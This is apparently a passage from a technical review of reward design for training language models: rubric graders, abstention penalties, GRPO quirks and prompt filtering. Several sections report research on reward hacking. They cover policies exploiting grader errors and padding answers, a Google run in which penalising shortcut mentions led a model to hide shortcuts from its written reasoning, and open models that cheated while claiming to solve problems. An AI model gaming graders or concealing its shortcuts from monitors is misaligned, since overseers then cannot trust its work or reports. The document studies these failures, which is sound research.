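A reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the lowest and highest scores, so turning it into a rubric added the other 4.2. The HealthBench gains also need some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main test, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem.

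### Expert-written and machine-written rubrics

The table suggests that a language model can write rubrics as well as physicians can, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites much less favourable results. On 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones improved LLM judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The machine-written ones tended to cover format and length and to miss unstated requirements, such as whether a plan was feasible. In another test, simply asking a model for a rubric lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better answer from 55.6% to 42.9%.

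The rubric writer's knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Gunjal and colleagues' models had a reference answer, and the score fell by 3.9 points without it. The 1,147 pairs were also chosen to be hard.

#### How Rubricon improves a draft

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, try to close the gap by testing each draft on real answers:

1. A language model writes five rubrics. The program keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's.
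2. It adds criteria from the other drafts and from requirements in the prompt. It also generates deliberately bad answers, and answers meant to meet every criterion, and adds criteria for any faults or omissions the rubric misses.
3. It removes criteria that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer could meet.

For the first and last steps, the program calculates each criterion's strong–weak edge:

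$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The program deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10. This filter relies on the same assumption as the Olmo 3 pairs, that the stronger model usually writes the better answer.

To test the rubrics, the team ranked answers from eight other models, once with the machine-written rubric and once with an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.359 for first drafts, 0.408 after one round of improvement and 0.428 after two. The best earlier method reached 0.393. In the first round, the largest gain, 0.026, came from the deliberately bad answers.

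Training Qwen3.5-9B with these rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training with rubrics from the best earlier method. The experiment had no run with the physicians' own rubrics, so it can't show whether machine-written ones are good enough to replace them. A correlation of 0.428 still means that many answers are in a different order from the expert's, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

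Even an expert's rubric is an imperfect standard. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal tasks in which scoring answers against a rubric produced a ranking that correlated with their order of quality at only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for comparing the answers in pairs. Lawyers may recognise the better answer without being able to list everything that makes it better.

### When the grader credits what isn't there

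A rubric reward can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to separate these failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training.

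GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each field.

#### The exploitation rate

As training continues, the grader credits criteria that it had previously marked as unmet. Some of these credits reflect better answers and others reflect grader errors. The exploitation rate is the weighted share that the whole panel rejects:

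$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the panel unanimously rejects only the one with a weight of 5, the rate is 5/10 = 50%.

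| | Weak grader, first to last checkpoints | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as an error only if every panel member judges it to be one.

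The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting errors. If the grader makes a steady number of random mistakes, they will make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements become rare.

Scores on HealthBench give more direct evidence that quality declined. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

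Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, but *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers as a check. In medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

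#### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. Almost all fell into three groups:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted only some of them. For example, it might require an answer to recommend urgent care and explain why, and the grader passes an answer that gives no reason.
- In 35%, the grader treated something unstated as stated. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ, but the grader credits it with asking.
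- In 29%, the grader matched the topic but not the exact claim. It might accept "see a doctor if it lasts three days" as advice to get urgent care now.

The last mistake would raise answer A's score from 0.66 to 1.0, and GRPO would then favour A over B. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same.

Fan and Yoon tested how much graders' scores depended on the required content. In 1,000 rollouts, they had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met a chosen criterion. GPT-4o-mini still awarded 82.0% of the credits it had given before, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general remarks unrelated to the criterion, the graders still awarded 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these shares by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting unrelated remarks did.

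#### A test that needs no outside grader

A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a test that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The test then measures how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\right]$$

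Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A value closer to zero means the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric. The comparison is useful because the policy does far better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 with the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak grader never exceeded 0.38 without it.

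Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But $\Delta$ measures how close the policy is to answers written for the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric itself is incomplete.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

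The panel also compared the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 help explain the reversal.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
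|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a symptom, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% concerned correctness or things to avoid. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met for correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

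Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As a policy met more of the "include" criteria for a prompt, its answers contained more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. The extra errors seem to come mainly from the larger number of claims.

The judges without a rubric still had a detailed prompt with instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those instructions may account for some of the preference for the original model.

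The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop may be due to length, since answers to these prompts grew 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on faults, but that can't explain the difference, because the policy didn't train on those rubrics and the judges giving the ratings didn't see them.

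### A rival explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces the reversal but attributes it mainly to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a policy trained this way produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' main criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

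The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and changed one part of the reward at a time. Appropriateness measures whether an answer meets general physician criteria that training didn't use, and coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
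| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A failure clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the credit for its group. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the loss. But every version stayed well below the untrained model, so summing can't be the only cause.

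The choice of groups can also change which answer scores higher. In the fever example, if urgent care and avoiding aspirin form one group, and warning signs and feeds form another, answer B scores 0.66 and A scores 0.34. If urgent care is grouped with warning signs instead, and the other two criteria are left separate, B loses credit for its correct advice and scores 0.31, below A's 0.41.

Fine-tuning on ready-made answers from the same rubric dataset did better than any of these rewards. It brought appropriateness to 66.3 and the HealthBench score to 35.1, although accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, fell by 5.7 points. A developer who already has good answers should therefore try supervised fine-tuning before paying for a grader.

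### Evidence for the proposed remedies

A stronger grader helps, but it doesn't stop answers from getting longer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, it cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics and five different graders. When the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters.

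A length penalty raised the HealthBench score under GPT-4o-mini from 0.296 to 0.314. But Liu and colleagues' test cut off long answers at the limit, which gave short ones an advantage. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the table above, where shorter answers hardly improved appropriateness.

In a fuller test, averaging two graders' scores gave 0.307, while using each grader alone gave 0.296 and 0.338. Excluding the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the graders disagreed most raised the averaged result to 0.347. GPT-4o-mini graded these tests, so a lead of only 0.009 over the better single grader is weak evidence that combining them helps.

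*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that passes the whole rubric despite a serious fault, and another adds a negative criterion to catch it. In the paper's example, the first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so it passes an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The method raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1% and gave the best result in 13 of 15 training comparisons.

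A criterion against a fault helps only if the grader can recognise the fault. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash spotted 70% of replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A grader like this would often miss violations of a rule against padding. In the earlier experiment, failure clauses raised appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

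Fan and Yoon's grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether that content is supported. It uses only the lowest, so an answer gets no credit for a criterion if the required content is missing. The grader also rates the whole answer for relevance, coherence and concision, and multiplies the rubric reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of these ratings. A $Q$ of 0.2 cuts the reward by 40%.

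The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points and scores on HealthBench's hardest prompts by about 3 points. It also revises the rubric during training and adds a separate question-answering test to the reward, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the evidence checks.

In medicine, one overall score covering all the rubric's criteria did as well as rewritten groups of criteria with failure clauses, and it needs no grouping. In science, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. Science criteria often require a full derivation, and a grader may struggle to check many derivations at once.

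**Random omission.** *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. For Qwen3-8B, omitting half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, as graded by Claude. But without any omission, the science score had peaked at 67.5% earlier in training, so stopping at that peak would have helped more than omitting criteria, provided that the developer could detect it.

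## What the reward formula encourages

Better graders and fuller rubrics make judgements more accurate. A formula then turns each judgement into a number for training, and the choice of formula changes what the policy learns even when every judgement is right.

### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Most verifiers give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a user asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date is right about once in 365 attempts. Guessing therefore earns slightly more on average than admitting ignorance, and it never earns less.

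Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and only the tenth could give any credit for "I don't know". Developers who pick models by these scores therefore also favour guessing.

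A common remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-c$ and "I don't know" earns 0. If the policy's answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q - c(1-q)$$

which is above zero only if

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the threshold is one half. The expected reward for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 when a policy is 60% likely to be right and −0.2 when it is 40% likely, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They recommend stating the threshold in each test question, so that the required level of caution is explicit.

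#### What a penalty of 1 did

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for factual questions. The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The three-way reward gave 0 for "I don't know", which makes $c$ equal to 1. The table shows averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents.

| Documents | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
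|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half but also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 8 points. On these averages, the three-way policy is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 0.13 times the benefit of a correct one, or 0.27 times with documents.

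The difference comes from how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose six of eight rollouts are wrong and two say "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, all eight get −1, so their advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. Under the three-way reward, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If some rollouts are correct, "I don't know" still has a positive advantage as long as wrong rollouts outnumber correct ones, which is the same 50% threshold.

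Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the same behaviour less well. Wei and colleagues also sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed its label to "I don't know" if none was correct, and fine-tuned on the result. Without documents, Llama then answered 19.9% of questions correctly and 33.5% wrongly, both worse than with the three-way reward.

#### When the policy stops trying

A penalty can also make a policy abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward pushed a model into an "abstention trap" early in training, before it had explored enough to find correct answers. Most of the groups that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and "I don't know". The trap is hard to leave because once all rollouts in a group abstain, they earn the same reward and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

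Frequent abstention isn't always a collapse, though. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 9% of the time after Wei and colleagues' three-way training without documents. With the two-way reward, it answered nearly every question and was right 13% of the time, so with a 50% threshold it should abstain on most of them.

Other projects adjust the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets this reward at $1-\hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the model's estimated chance of answering the question correctly. Answering earns $\hat q$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when $\hat q$ is above one half. The method also adjusts the reward when the model's overall refusal rate moves away from what these estimates predict. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning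 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A model may already encode some information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% in GPQA. It would have got most of these questions wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% relative to its earlier level. The paper attributes this partly to a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easiest to keep the confident correct answers and change the uncertain ones.

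#### How GRPO can erase the size of the penalty

A fixed penalty suits only one level of caution, but a user with a medical question may want more certainty than one preparing for a pub quiz. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, stated the required confidence in the prompt and varied the penalty to match, but the trained model did not follow the instruction.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Take the six wrong answers and two abstentions again, but with a penalty of 9 instead of 1. The mean falls to −6.75 and the standard deviation rises to 3.90, so "I don't know" still has an advantage of +1.73. In general, if a share $\rho$ of the rollouts earns the higher of two rewards, the advantages are

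$$\hat A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and the rewards themselves have dropped out. The size of the penalty can affect only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. With just two rollouts per prompt it would have no effect at all. A correct answer would gain as much against an abstention as a wrong one would lose, so the threshold would be 50% whatever the penalty.

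The proposed remedy, RLEC, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, prompts that require high confidence can outweigh the others, because the penalty for a wrong answer is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the required confidence, and it grows rapidly as $p$ approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. For a 90% target, the rewards for correct and wrong answers start at 1 and −9 and end at 0.1 and −0.9. The threshold stays at 90% because both rewards change by the same factor.

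With RLEC, Qwen3-4B-Base did respond to the target in the prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. The formula sets the right threshold, but the model also has to judge accurately how likely it is to be correct.

#### Rewarding an honest estimate of confidence

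Instead of abstaining, a policy can answer and report how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward for this called RLCR. If $s$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (s-a)^2$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. The policy maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, $q$. That expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, so the policy also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be correct.

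Honest confidence isn't enough on its own, as another scoring rule illustrates. The logarithmic score also favours honest estimates, but with it the expected reward becomes

$$q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

For a question that the policy gets right 34% of the time, the expected reward for an honest attempt is about −0.30. A deliberately useless answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the policy does better by not trying. Honest attempts have a positive expected reward only when $q$ is above about 65%.

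Damani and colleagues saw this in a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared score, its accuracy was 34.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the squared penalty is safer because it cannot exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer.

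### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this weakens the effect of training on each token of a long answer. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the coefficients per token are as follows.

| Rollout | Advantage | Per token, 200 tokens | Per token, 1,000 tokens |
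|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0087 | +0.0017 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0029 | −0.0006 |

Training favours shorter correct answers and discourages longer wrong answers less than shorter ones, so a policy that is likely to be wrong has an incentive to write more. The effect may also speed up learning to abstain, if "I don't know" takes fewer tokens than an attempt.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check if we made an error". R1-Zero's answers with more of this self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

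They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the divisions by length and by standard deviation. In both runs, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward's rise slowed, answers kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with about the same accuracy overall. Some of the growth therefore accompanied real improvement, and some came from the formula. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, although only the division by length would directly favour long wrong answers.

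The problem also appeared in implementations of PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO builds. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's own formula doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, lists seven other methods that leave the division out.

#### Is dividing by the standard deviation a mistake?

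Liu and colleagues' second objection is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and suggests that GRPO nearly ignores evenly split groups, but the average size of the advantages in a group of eight doesn't support that claim.

| Correct rollouts | With the division | Without it |
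|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

GRPO still pushes hardest on the evenly split question. The division only narrows the difference, from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on the aim. Without the division, training raises the average of each question's pass rate $p$, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Bay and Yearick cite a proof that GRPO instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ when groups are large and clipping is ignored. On that scale, going from 1% to 5% on a hard question counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 54%. A developer who wants progress on hard problems may welcome this, but the scale is symmetrical, so going from 95% to 99% on an easy question counts as much as going from 1% to 5% on a hard one.

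Removing the division still leaves the advantages inexact. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes a distortion that arises because groups in which all rollouts get the same score drop out. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, two thirds of its groups of eight contain no correct rollout. The remaining groups have an average pass rate of about 15%, so GRPO compares each rollout with a baseline that is too high.

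### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

When the reward comes from a learned model instead of an answer key, the gaps between its scores matter as well as their order. Razin and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy tends to write. They call the spread of those scores the reward variance. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have low reward variance.

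Suppose the policy gives three kinds of answer to the counting problem, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | Share of rollouts | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, clearly explained | 10% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 47, poorly explained | 15% | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 53 | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one of them wrong. In basic policy gradient training, which doesn't rescale the rewards, each answer has an adjustable number $z_i$ that determines its probability $\pi_i$. An update changes it by

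$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $r_i$ the answer's score and $\bar r$ the average score over all rollouts. For the wrong answer, $r_i - \bar r$ is −0.0035 with model A and −0.24 with model B. Adding up the effect on all three answers, the first update with model B improves the policy's true average quality about 70 times as fast.

Model B isn't the better teacher in every respect, because it would lead the policy to prefer the poor explanation if training continued for long enough. Razin and colleagues measure how long the policy takes to improve by a set amount, so their result matters most to developers who stop training early, as many do to limit reward hacking.

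The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. If the correct answer to a problem is 47, a reward model that scores 47 high, 53 almost as high, and 8 low can improve a policy that often answers 8, but it provides little training signal for a policy whose only remaining mistake is 53. Tests such as RewardBench can't detect this difference because they measure the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, regardless of the policy being trained.

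A simple fix for model A in the example is to multiply its scores by 100. GRPO does something similar for each prompt when it divides by the standard deviation. With that division, model A's first update would be about 90% as effective as model B's. The same operation that erased the size of He and colleagues' penalty can therefore correct for a reward model's scores being too close together. But if model A's differences of 0.01 were random error, GRPO would enlarge the error just as much.

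### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating, for example by satisfying a test without solving the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too, so the model was penalised for writing that it planned to take one.

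The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
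- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, going by the second figure, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. The 61% drop therefore probably reflects fewer or milder words about shortcuts more than shortcuts the model stopped mentioning altogether.

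The reward formula encourages the policy to use shortcuts without mentioning them. If a shortcut earns 1 and mentioning it subtracts 0.5, the policy gets 0.5 if it mentions the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. It could also avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it would then have to solve the task properly to earn the same 1, and on a hard task that is much harder than leaving out a sentence. The policy can learn to hide shortcuts even if the grader correctly labels every mention of one.

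In a comparable Google run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, and against the idea that a model stops explaining a trick once it becomes routine.

The evidence about the shortcuts themselves is weaker. Policies often find more shortcuts as training goes on, and the quoted passage doesn't report how common they became in the comparison run, so the 26% rise may have had nothing to do with the penalty. A single small run can't establish how large the effect would be in a bigger model or with a different penalty. The figures also don't show that the model intended to hide anything, because training would favour reasoning without the penalised words whether or not it did.

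*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. When training included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, they still cheated, but wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. The penalty discourages text that the starting model would have been unlikely to write, which may well include a plan to cheat, even though it doesn't target words about cheating.

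Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why. To work out which pressure changed which behaviour, researchers need to measure the pressures separately. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring them. Such measurements could help separate the penalty's effect on the words from its effect on the shortcuts in a run like Google's.

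## Choosing which examples to train on

A correct judgement and a sensible reward formula still teach nothing if the policy already answers the prompt perfectly. The counting problem is good practice for a model that sometimes forgets the overlap, and a waste of computation for one that never does. An example's usefulness therefore depends on the model. One way to define it is

$$U(x,\theta) = S(\theta_x) - S(\theta)$$

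where $S$ is the model's score on the tasks the developer cares about, $\theta$ its current parameters and $\theta_x$ its parameters after training on example $x$. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every example, so developers use cheaper indicators. In RLVR the usual one is the pass rate. For preference pairs it is often a score from a second judge.

### Groups that teach nothing

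A GRPO group has no effect if its rollouts all succeed or all fail. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ rollouts is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Wasted groups, 8 rollouts | Wasted groups, 16 rollouts | Reward variance, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% | 0.05 |
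| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 0.01 |

*DARE* (2026) treats the variance in the last column as a measure of how much the policy can learn from a prompt. This variance is highest when the policy succeeds half the time.

### Filtering by pass rate before training

Most problems in a public collection can be useless for training a strong model. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answer about 78,000 maths problems eight times each. It solved roughly 81% of them every time, never solved 6%, and had mixed results on only 12%. Training on the whole collection raised its average on eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. In a smaller test, 862 problems with mixed results were better training data than the full set of 6,922 they came from.

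A pass rate measured on one model is a poor guide for another. Among 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano didn't always solve, about a third changed category (never, sometimes or always solved) when gpt-oss-120b answered them instead. Pass rates also depend on the permitted answer length. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of these problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of the failures were probably answers cut off by the limit.

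Developers choose different pass-rate cut-offs. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains models to analyse data, samples eight answers per prompt and keeps prompts with pass rates between 10% and 80%. *QUBRIC* (2026), which trains with rubrics, keeps those between 20% and 50%. Training without a filter lowered its score on a set of hard chat prompts by 6.8 points. Of the three bands its developers tried, 10% to 30% gave the weakest results, but it also left only 3,500 examples instead of about 8,000. They conclude that having a filter matters more than its exact limits.

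#### How many rollouts a reliable filter needs

A policy that solves a prompt 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. To measure how much this affects prompt selection, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, selected the prompts that a small Qwen model solved at most 10% of the time, then repeated the selection with new rollouts. With 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, only 63% to 73% of the prompts that appeared in either selection appeared in both. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 rollouts per prompt.

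Few developers have the compute to estimate each problem's difficulty from 242 rollouts. *CircuitLens* (2026) reports that using only four rollouts for each of 16,478 problems required generating 65,912 answers before training began. With 242 rollouts each, the total would be about 4 million.

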